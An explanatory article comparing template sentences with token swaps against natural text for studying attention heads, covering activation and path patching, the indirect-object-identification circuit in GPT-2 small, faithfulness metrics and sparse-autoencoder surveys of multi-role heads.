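# Template sentences and natural text in the study of attention heads

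## What an attention head computes and what a test sentence holds fixed

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, that moves information between the words of a text. At each word, it computes how much to read from every earlier word, then adds a transformed copy of what it read to the model's working data at the current word. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 144 attention heads. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, so they want to know what individual heads do.

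Researchers have two main ways to find out what an attention head does. They can write a short sentence, change one word in it and record what changes inside the model, or they can run the model on stories, news and web pages and look for regularities in the head's behaviour across thousands of passages. Understanding what each method misses requires knowing what a head computes.

### From tokens to attention weights

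Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The split can depend on a single space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and two ("R" and "alph") when none does. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and GPT-2 small adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

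The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that token. The stream holds one vector per token, which at any depth is the sum of its starting value and everything earlier layers have added. Every head reads from this stream. A typical layer has a group of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP block (a small conventional neural network) that processes each position on its own. Only the heads carry information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

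Each head owns a few matrices whose values the model learned in training. Multiplying the residual stream at a token by three of them, W_Q, W_K and W_V, gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Let i be the query token, the one the head is reading for, and j a key token, one it may read from. The attention score is the dot product of query and key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of their length d:

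score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot product by √d because it has variance d if the entries of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, long vectors would produce very large scores and make the model hard to train. Their heads used vectors of length 64, so they divided by 8.

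Scores can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax turns them into shares:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens m that token i can read from. In models that generate text from left to right, those are token i itself and the tokens before it; the model sets the score of any later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The weights for one query token add up to 1. Suppose the query token is the last in a five-token sentence, and a head gives the fourth token a score of 3, the third a score of 1, and the other three a score of 0. The weights are about 0.78 for the fourth token, 0.11 for the third, and 0.04 for each of the others. Each additional point of difference between two scores multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 2.7.

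The head then computes the attention-weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by a last matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query token.

Researchers label heads by layer and then by number within the layer, but their notation differs slightly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write 9.9 for head 9 in layer 9 and count from zero, so the twelve layers of GPT-2 small run from 0 to 11. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, write (3,2) for head 2 in layer 3 and count layers from one. They also use "attention score" for what is evidently the weight after the softmax. This usage is common enough to cause confusion.

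### What changes when one word changes

Consider two sentences:

"She liked the marinated lamb."

"She liked the friendly lamb."

Rivière and Trott use the pair to study how models handle ambiguous words. It comes from *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021), a dataset built around 112 such words. "Lamb" means the meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and the animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". Both sentences fill the template "She liked the ___ lamb". A template is a sentence with one or more open slots, and its fixed words are its frame. Replacing "marinated" with "friendly" is a token swap.

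The frame gives both sentences five words and the same syntax, with the modifier directly before the noun, and the other four words are identical. Swapping the modifier still changes several things at once, because "marinated" and "friendly" differ in meaning, in frequency and in how well they go with "lamb". The frame itself sometimes has to change too. For 13 of their words, Trott and Bergen had to switch between "a" and "an" in at least one sentence.

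Two sentences with the same number of words can still differ in length, because a model's input is measured in tokens. A tokenizer may well split a rarer word such as "marinated" into several tokens while leaving "friendly" whole. "Lamb" would then sit at a different position in the two sentences, and a head that is sensitive to position could respond to the shift instead of the meaning. Wang and colleagues avoid this by filling their 15 templates with names, places and objects that are single tokens. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) does the same with nouns and verbs, in pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" (is) and "The keys to the cabinet" (are).

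If every word in the lamb sentences is one token, the residual streams at "She", "liked" and "the" are the same in both runs, because no token attends to later ones. The streams first differ at the modifier. The stream at "lamb" is still the same when it enters the first layer, because no head has yet copied anything into it. A first-layer head therefore computes the same query at "lamb" in both runs, and any change in its score for the modifier must come from the modifier's key. From the second layer on, the stream at "lamb" may contain information from "marinated" or "friendly", so the query and the key can both change.

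Natural text offers none of this control. It is text that someone wrote for a purpose other than testing a model, such as a recipe, a news report or a children's story. "Lamb" can follow "marinated" in a recipe and "friendly" in a children's story, but the two texts also differ in nearly every other respect.

Either method can measure a head's similarity response, meaning how its attention between two tokens changes with how similar the tokens are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes query-key products as similarity scores, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the tokens themselves have much in common, because two different learned matrices produce the query and the key from the stream. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, which is as steep a similarity response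 as a head can have, and others that attend mostly to the previous token whatever it is, which is close to no response. To measure the response in the lamb template, one would keep "lamb" as the query token, fill the slot with words that range from similar to "lamb" to very different from it (for example, by the angle between their vectors), and record the attention each time. The score and the weight may change differently, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other words in the sentence.

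### Interventions and how to score them

Watching attention leaves open what it does for the model, so researchers also interfere with the model while it runs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the effect on the model's output. The simplest version sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they replaced the head's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. The average keeps what those sentences share and discards what varies. For example, if the reference set is "She liked the ___ lamb" with a hundred different modifiers, a head's average output at "lamb" may still reflect that some modifier preceded the noun, but not which one.

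Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, divides the procedure into two prompts and three runs. Here the first run would process the "marinated" sentence and save one head's output at "lamb". The second would process the "friendly" sentence unchanged. The third would process the "friendly" sentence again, with the saved output replacing the head's own. If the model's prediction in the third run moves towards that of the first, the patched value carried information about the modifier. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the method always picks up the difference between the two prompts. Components that detect that the text is English, or that "lamb" is a noun, do the same thing in both runs, so patching them doesn't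 change the prediction.

The usual measure of "moves towards" is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right next token minus that of a chosen wrong one. If both sentences continue "because it was so", the two tokens could be "tender" and "tame". With invented figures, the logit of "tender" minus that of "tame" might be 3 after "marinated" and −2 after "friendly". If patching one head in the "friendly" run raises the difference to 0.5, the head has moved it 2.5 points across a gap of 5, or half the way. Yao and colleagues call this ratio sufficiency. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a head that favours adjectives after "so". But Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower the logit of whichever word was ahead. In the example, a patch that removed all preference between the two words would bring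 the difference to 0, which would look like a 40 per cent effect. They recommend checking the two logits separately as well.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a task. For the lamb sentences, it might contain a head that copies information about the modifier to "lamb", neurons that determine whether "lamb" means meat or an animal, and a later head that copies the result to the end of the sentence. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when everything outside it takes values from a contrasting input, such as the "friendly" sentence when testing the "marinated" one. The best-known circuit is the set of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues proposed for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced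 the outputs of the model's other heads with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The intact model had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of it, a faithfulness of 87 per cent.

### Attending, writing and mattering

Claims about what a head "does" often run together where it attends, what it writes, and whether the output depends on it.

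Elhage and colleagues show that W_Q and W_K determine which tokens a head moves information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it moves and in what form, so an attention weight doesn't show what a head writes. A weight of 0.78 from "lamb" to "marinated" is compatible with a head that copies something about food, one that copies only the fact that the previous word ended in "-ed", and one that cancels what an earlier head wrote. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three heads, which they called name movers, that attend from the end of the sentence to the right name and raise its logit. They also found two heads that attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Someone who looked only at attention weights would put all five heads in the same category.

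Ablation does not always show whether a model depends on a head. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over work they had not been doing before. The small drop shows that the model could perform the task without the name movers, but not that they had contributed nothing. A large attention weight does not establish that a head is important either, since a head can read heavily from a token and write something that no later component uses.

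### The trade-off

With a template, only the swap differs between the inputs, so a researcher can trace a change in the output to it. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patching result is shown only for the prompts tested. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about their diagrams in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They name each head after its role on the prompt in question and do not generally expect that to be its only role elsewhere. Natural text covers the uses a head has in practice, but the neighbouring words, syntax and topic all vary together, so any of them could explain a pattern in the head's attention. A compromise is to vary the frame deliberately, for instance by also testing the same two modifiers in "The lamb that she liked was ___".

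Researchers disagree on four points about how much one gives up by choosing either design. The first is how far the words around two tokens alter a head's response to their similarity, and so how well a curve measured in one sentence frame predicts the curve in another. The second is whether a head that links "lamb" to its modifier in one sentence keeps that role in a sentence built differently. Third, researchers who analyse two templates for the same task may find two different sets of components, which could be two mechanisms or two partial views of one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether circuits can differ in structure and still work on each other's inputs. The fourth point concerns induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Researchers commonly identify them by feeding the model random tokens and then the same tokens again, but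 they disagree about how well a high score on that test predicts what the same head does on prose.

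## The case for swapping one token in a fixed sentence

GPT-2 small does more than pick "Mary" over "John" when it processes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Other parts of the network respond to the text being English, to the start of a second clause, to a verb of giving that still lacks a recipient, to names already in the text (which tend to recur) and to how common each name is. These processes all occur in the same run and affect the same prediction. For researchers who prefer templates, the basic difficulty is that a head's behavior on one sentence could be part of any of these processes, and a larger collection of sentences brings in more of them.

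Their answer is to run a second sentence that differs in one word. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right completion changes from "Mary" to "John", but the language and clause structure stay the same and the recipient is still missing. As with the lamb sentences, patching barely affects the circuits that process only what the two sentences share. The researcher doesn't have to understand these circuits, or even know they exist. On natural text, she can correct only for differences she has thought of and measured.

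### Choosing what differs

The choice of swap also determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from an Italian translation of the prompt shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Patching between a prompt that ends "in the city of" and one that ends "in the country of" shows which components determine the kind of fact to retrieve. In the name sentences, replacing the second "John" with a third name, so that no name repeats, identifies components that respond to repetition.

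Matching the number of tokens also matters for patching, because the method usually copies values position by position. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbot answers, has to compare texts of different lengths. It cuts the saved values to the length of the target text and copies them at the positions both texts share. If one text has an extra word near the start, every later value is copied to the wrong word.

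Instead of swapping a word, researchers can add random noise to its vector. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares the two methods. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak importance measured for the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a word swap. On the name sentences, noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although this head normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred before. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data and so breaks the mechanism under study. They recommend swaps because a swapped sentence is still an ordinary sentence.

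They also recommend scoring the result by the logit difference. This cancels whatever raises both answers, and it suits the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the difference between "Mary" and "John" whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how probable "Mary" already was. Raising a logit by 2 can add one percentage point or forty.

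Researchers can use a matched pair to test two different things, depending on which way they copy. Copying from the intact sentence into the altered one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary to keep the answer. Suppose a later head needs input from both of two earlier heads. Restoring only one of them has no effect, but disrupting either one does damage. If the later head can use either input, the results are reversed. A researcher who copies in only one direction may therefore miss both earlier heads.

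### Fifteen templates and a contrasting set

The classic application of the method is Wang and colleagues' study of sentences like the one about Mary and John. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), after the grammatical role of the missing name. A simple solution is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", and filled the slots from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Each template also had a version with the first two names in the opposite order. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of cases.

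The contrasting sentences have three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". Averages over IOI sentences would not have worked, because a name repeats in every IOI sentence and the averages would still carry that information. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each template, because the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

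### How path patching traced the circuit

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output and lets the change spread through every later layer. It therefore doesn't distinguish a head that acts on the prediction directly from one that acts through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It tests the direct connection from one head, the sender, to a receiver, which can be the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. It takes four runs of the model:

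1. Run the model on the three-name sentence and save all activations.
2. Run it on the IOI sentence and save those as well.
3. Run it on the IOI sentence again with every head frozen at its saved IOI output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. The MLP blocks compute as usual. Record what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything else compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

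Because the other heads are frozen in the third run, the sender's altered output can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. A large fall in the logit difference means the model relies on this connection.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large fall when the receiver was the end of the residual stream. These heads, the name movers, gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues tested whether they copy names by passing the residual stream at a name through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. The same name was among the five highest logits in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

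They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four heads that steer the name movers away from "John". Next, they made the value inputs of those four heads the receiver and found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has seven groups of heads, shown here for the sentence about Mary and John.

| Group | Heads | Where they act and what they mainly attend to | Contribution |
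|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", to the first "John" | Record that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last "to", to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
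| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last "to", to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last "to", to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At the last "to", to one or both names | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

One experiment shows particularly well what a template makes possible. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers to avoid: the name "John", or the position where "John" first stood. In ordinary sentences the two go together. In a template they come apart. Exchanging the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John ...") moves the first "John" but keeps the repeated name. Putting new names in the same pattern keeps the position and changes the name. The researchers patched the S-inhibition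 heads' outputs from six such sets of sentences into the original ones. The intact logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the name signal was random and the position signal correct, and to −0.99 when the position signal pointed to the wrong place and the name signal was correct. The six results fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if that signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. "Name" takes the same values, or 0 for a random name. Position counted for more than twice as much as the name itself, and the average error was 7 per cent of the intact difference. It would be very hard to find natural passages that separate the two signals so cleanly.

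### How complete the explanation is

The 87 per cent faithfulness score measures how well the circuit works alone. If a model had two parallel mechanisms for the same task, a circuit containing only one of them could pass this test, so Wang and colleagues added two more criteria.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the full model respond alike to damage. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads in the circuit. Removing K from both should leave a small gap:

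|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The gap was small when the researchers removed a random set of heads or a whole group. When they searched for the worst case, adding one head at a time to the set, it rose to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. (The faithfulness figure is also 87 per cent, but this is a coincidence.) The sets found by this search mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. So the 26-head account is badly wrong about how GPT-2 small behaves when certain sets of heads are removed.

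The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit matters. A head passes if there is some set K of other heads such that, once K is removed, removing the head as well changes the result. All 26 heads passed, but a small change was enough to pass. The weakest backup heads changed the logit difference by about 0.04, roughly 1 per cent of the original.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few weaker heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the complete circuit's differed by 0.46. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit that misses some helpful heads and all the harmful ones can look perfect, because the two omissions offset each other. The 26 heads in the complete circuit also rely on the MLP blocks, which the study left in place throughout. Removing all the MLP blocks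 after the first layer reversed the model's preference, giving a logit difference of −1.1.

### How later work changed the reading

Researchers still use the IOI circuit as a benchmark, but they no longer treat the 87 per cent as a property of the circuit alone. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with slightly different methods. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. The score fell when they used values from single three-name sentences instead of averages, and fell again when they ablated at every token position.

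Scores also varied widely between individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The order of the first two names also affected the score, which was higher on "John and Mary ... John" than on "Mary and John ... John". Averaging over templates can hide such differences.

The size of the circuit depends just as much on the test. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counted the connections needed to reach a given faithfulness on IOI. A standard model needed 1,000 for 85 per cent, 4,000 for 90 per cent and 16,000 for 95 per cent. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that was sufficient by its own test, and in GPT-2 small that set was three of the four S-inhibition heads. This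 need not contradict the 26 heads, because a late head's output already includes the results of the earlier heads that fed it, so a sufficient set can be small.

The identification of the main heads has held up better. Zhang and Nanda patched one head at a time, swapping words and measuring the logit difference, and every head they detected belonged to the published circuit. They detected only one of the three name movers, but three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers. The descriptions of some roles have changed. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, reinterpreted negative name mover 10.7 as a head that suppresses the copying of words already in the text, a role not specific to names. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the 2022 circuit, with this revised role, to test its method. Others have since tried the circuit on altered prompts,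 and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies the task in six models on 165 natural sentence frames.

### The half of the task that cancels

To complete the sentence about Mary and John, a model must work out that a name should come next and which name it should be. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) object in *Summing Up the Facts* that Wang and colleagues explained only the second. Wang and colleagues' design removes the first in two ways. The logit difference cancels anything that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. The contrasting sentences also end where a name is due, so a head replaced by its average still passes on the information that a name should come next. All 15 templates end in "to" just before the missing name, and 13 of them describe giving something.

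The logit difference ignores the probability that the model gives to words other than "Mary" and "John". GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, so much of the rest must go to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task, 79.7 per cent, presumably because it requires the right name to be more probable than every other token.

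Chughtai and colleagues support the objection with a study of factual recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open research model. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and calculated how much each head added directly to the logits of many possible answers. They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it had read from. Some heads read mainly from the subject, "The Colosseum", and raised the logits of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from the relation, "is in the country of", and raised the names of many countries, not Italy in particular. Mixed heads did both, and the MLP blocks also raised countries in general. "Italy" ended up with the highest logit because both the subject and relation contributions raised it. The subject heads often raised facts about the subject that were irrelevant to the question. For example, one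 still promoted "basketball" when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan came from.

Suppose a researcher had studied this task with a matched pair, "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "The Louvre is in the country of", and scored it by the logit of "Italy" minus that of "France". The relation heads raise both countries by similar amounts in both sentences, so their effects would cancel out in the score. Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads and found that, on average, the model performed no worse. They took this as a sign that these heads don't depend on the subject. A researcher with only the matched pair could easily have concluded that the heads don't matter, although they help make the model answer with a country at all.

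Defenders of the template can reply that it was meant to answer a narrow question. Chughtai and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to ask which name the model picks, given that a name is due, and ask only that researchers say so. Wang and colleagues compare their work to biologists' use of model organisms, where close study of one species leads to discoveries that hold for others. The method can also be used to study how the model determines that a name is due, with a different pair of sentences. "John gave a drink to" and "John had a drink of" have the same number of words, and the logit of "Mary" minus that of "water" would pick out components that register whether a person or a substance should follow.

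This reply justifies studying one half of a task, but it doesn't guarantee that two such studies add up to an account of the whole. They would if separate components did the two jobs and the model summed their outputs. The mixed heads show that one head can do both. A researcher who varied only the subject would label such a head a subject head, one who varied only the relation would label it a relation head, and both labels would be incomplete. Changing the ablation brings the missing half back. Miller and colleagues advise setting outputs to zero if the circuit is meant to include the decision that a name comes next, but zeroing gave Wang and colleagues noisy results.

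The reply also leaves open how often the narrow question comes up. A head that moves names in IOI sentences may mostly do something else in ordinary text, and no number of name swaps would reveal this.

### What the lamb frame removes and what it fixes

The same distinction applies to "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Suppose that both modifiers are single tokens, and that a head at "lamb" gives "marinated" an attention score 2 points higher than it gives "friendly". The sentences have the same topic, length, word order and neighbouring words, so none of these can account for the 2-point difference by itself.

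They may still contribute in combination with the modifier. Write the head's score for modifier w in frame c as a sum of three parts:

score(w, c) = a(w) + b(c) + m(w, c)

The first part depends only on the modifier, the second only on the frame, and the third on the particular combination. Subtracting the score for "friendly" from the score for "marinated" in the same frame cancels b(c) exactly. The third part remains:

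difference = [a(marinated) − a(friendly)] + [m(marinated, c) − m(friendly, c)]

One frame gives only the total of the two brackets. A total of 2 could mean that the head prefers "marinated" by 2 points in every frame (the first bracket is 2 and the second is 0) or that the preference depends on something about this sentence (the first is 0 and the second is 2). For example, the head may respond to food words only when they stand directly before the noun. "She liked the marinated young lamb" and "She liked the friendly young lamb" would then show no difference. Trying a hundred other modifiers in the same frame wouldn't reveal this, because they would all stand directly before "lamb".

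The frame fixes other conditions in the same way. The modifier is always the only adjective, it always follows "the", and few other tokens compete with it for the head's attention. Most importantly, it always comes before the noun. In "The lamb that she liked was marinated", the modifier comes after the noun, so no head at "lamb" can read from it. If the model connects the two words, a head has to do so at "marinated" or later. The original frame therefore can't show whether a head that responds to an earlier modifier at "lamb" also helps connect the two words when the modifier comes later.

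## The case for studying heads on natural text

GPT-2 small learned to predict the next token of web pages, very few of which contain sentences like the one about Mary and John. Training adjusted each head to improve predictions across all of that text, so researchers who prefer natural text conclude that they have to study a head across all of it to learn what the head does. A template can't show whether a head's behavior on it is the head's main function, one of several unrelated functions, or a narrow instance of a more general one.

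Another objection concerns how researchers usually work. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), they choose a task, find the heads that matter to it, and name those heads after the task or their behaviour on it. This produces a list of head types with little understanding of how the types are related, and a head that does several things doesn't fit properly into the list. For example, "name mover" heads got their label from test sentences in which the right answer was always a name.

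Neuroscientists who study language have had much the same argument. Traditionally they isolated one process at a time, for instance by comparing brain activity for sentences with and without a particular syntactic structure. The findings were hard to generalise beyond the laboratory and hard to combine into one account of how people understand language, so many researchers began to scan people who were listening to stories. But many features of a story vary at once, and researchers have to find a way to quantify what the listener was processing at each moment. Language models are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can rerun a model on the same passage with one word changed or one head removed, while a person who hears a story again already knows it.

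### Heads with several unrelated jobs

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for browsing a head's behaviour across ordinary text, and they try it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A typical investigation goes as follows:

1. Compute several statistics for every head over a large body of text, plot the heads, and pick one with an extreme value.
2. Read passages in which this head attends strongly. Each token's colour shows the largest attention weight it gives to any key token, and pointing at it shows where the attention goes.
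3. Collect the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs with the largest outputs, and plot them in a few dimensions. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours.
4. Break the attention score for a single pair of tokens into contributions from features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that often has a recognisable meaning, such as "this token ends a line". A second network has learned these directions beforehand.
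5. Type in new sentences to test a guess.

One of the heads that Luger and colleagues studied came from earlier work on how the model places line breaks. It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps to measure the line's width. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from the end of a year to its beginning, because the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs, and they covered most of the examples examined. Someone who studied only line breaks would have described the first behaviour correctly but missed the other two.

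To find out how common such heads are, someone has to go through a whole model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and these directions serve as features. The survey had four steps:

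1. Run GPT-2 small on text. At each token, join the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, before the multiplication by W_O, into one vector z. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so z has 768.
2. Train an autoencoder for that layer, so that z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b. Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ is its strength at this token, and b is a constant vector. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any given token.
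3. Cut each direction dᵢ into 12 slices, one per head, and use their lengths to estimate how much of feature i comes from head k:

   share(i, k) = ‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢ,ⱼ‖

If all heads write a feature equally, each head's share of it is about 0.08. The next step is to take the ten features with the largest shares for each head, read the passages where each feature is strongest, and judge whether the ten belong together.

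All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, four had features in exactly two categories, and the remaining 82 per cent of heads had a more mixed set. Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different things.

Several of the heads they describe are also in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found with name templates, so the labels from the two methods can be compared.

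| Head | Role in the name sentences | Label from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token head | Duplicate tokens (8 of 10 features) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token head | Previous token (all features) |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition head | Phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "just because" |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "up", "full" and "hard" |
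| 10.2 | Backup name mover | Copying digits; completing links |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Completions of capital letters, with some tracking of context |

The labels from the template and from natural text agree for the two early heads, whose functions depend on repetition and position, and nearly agree for head 9.9. For the other heads, the template gave a role that would be hard to guess from ordinary text. Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look, since titles and capital letters often come with names. But phrases like "just because" have no obvious connection to steering attention away from "John".

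A label based on features could be an artefact of the autoencoder, so Kissane and colleagues checked head 10.2 without one. They built one set of texts in which the model has to copy a digit (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and another in which it has to complete the random-looking end of a picture link. They ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both sets.

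This supports the claim for one head. The figure of 90 per cent is less certain, because it depends on what counts as one role. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text and raise the logits of words that fit it. Krzyzanowski, who inspected all the heads, classed it as having several roles because some of the topics were unrelated, although the paper acknowledges that it could equally be called a general context head. The figure could also be too low, because ten features are a small sample and a head with ten related features may have another role further down the list. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat their figure as a lower bound.

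*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that some heads in more recent models (EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3) are also useful for several relations between words, across different language pairs and grammatical phenomena.

Labels from ordinary text can also improve an account based on templates. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers rely heavily on a signal about the position of the first "John", but they didn't know how the model represents that position. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that affected the model's choice of name. In ordinary text, these features respond to a repeated word that stood next to "and" when it first appeared. This suggested that the signal records whether the name came before or after "and".

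They tested the idea by replacing the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with those from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had new names and extra text in two places, but kept the order around "and", the model retained 93 per cent of its logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it retained 43 per cent. Other replacements for "and" gave between 29 per cent ("including") and 68 per cent ("plus"). Since "and" joins the two names in the original templates, swapping names could not have shown that the word mattered.

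### A general job behind a narrow one

Some heads look specialised on a template because the template contains only one instance of what they do. Earlier work at Anthropic found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions and copies its label to the output. When Luger and colleagues studied this head on ordinary text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Plots of its queries, keys and outputs showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

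Features gave a better idea of what the head does. In every example Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied content from the token it attended to, but how it chose that token varied. In a multiple-choice question, the token carried a feature for "correct answer". In a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers, other features marked the relevant content. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, finding the item that the text is about to mention again. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the job precise enough to check against the rest.

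McDougall and colleagues reinterpreted head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, previously described as a negative name mover, as a copy suppressor. On "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. They set out to show that copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

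They first ranked the model's predictions by how much removing the head increased the error, and sampled from the top 5 per cent, which accounted for half of the head's benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if the same earlier word was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and had one of the ten logits the head lowered most. Eighty per cent of the sampled cases met all three conditions.

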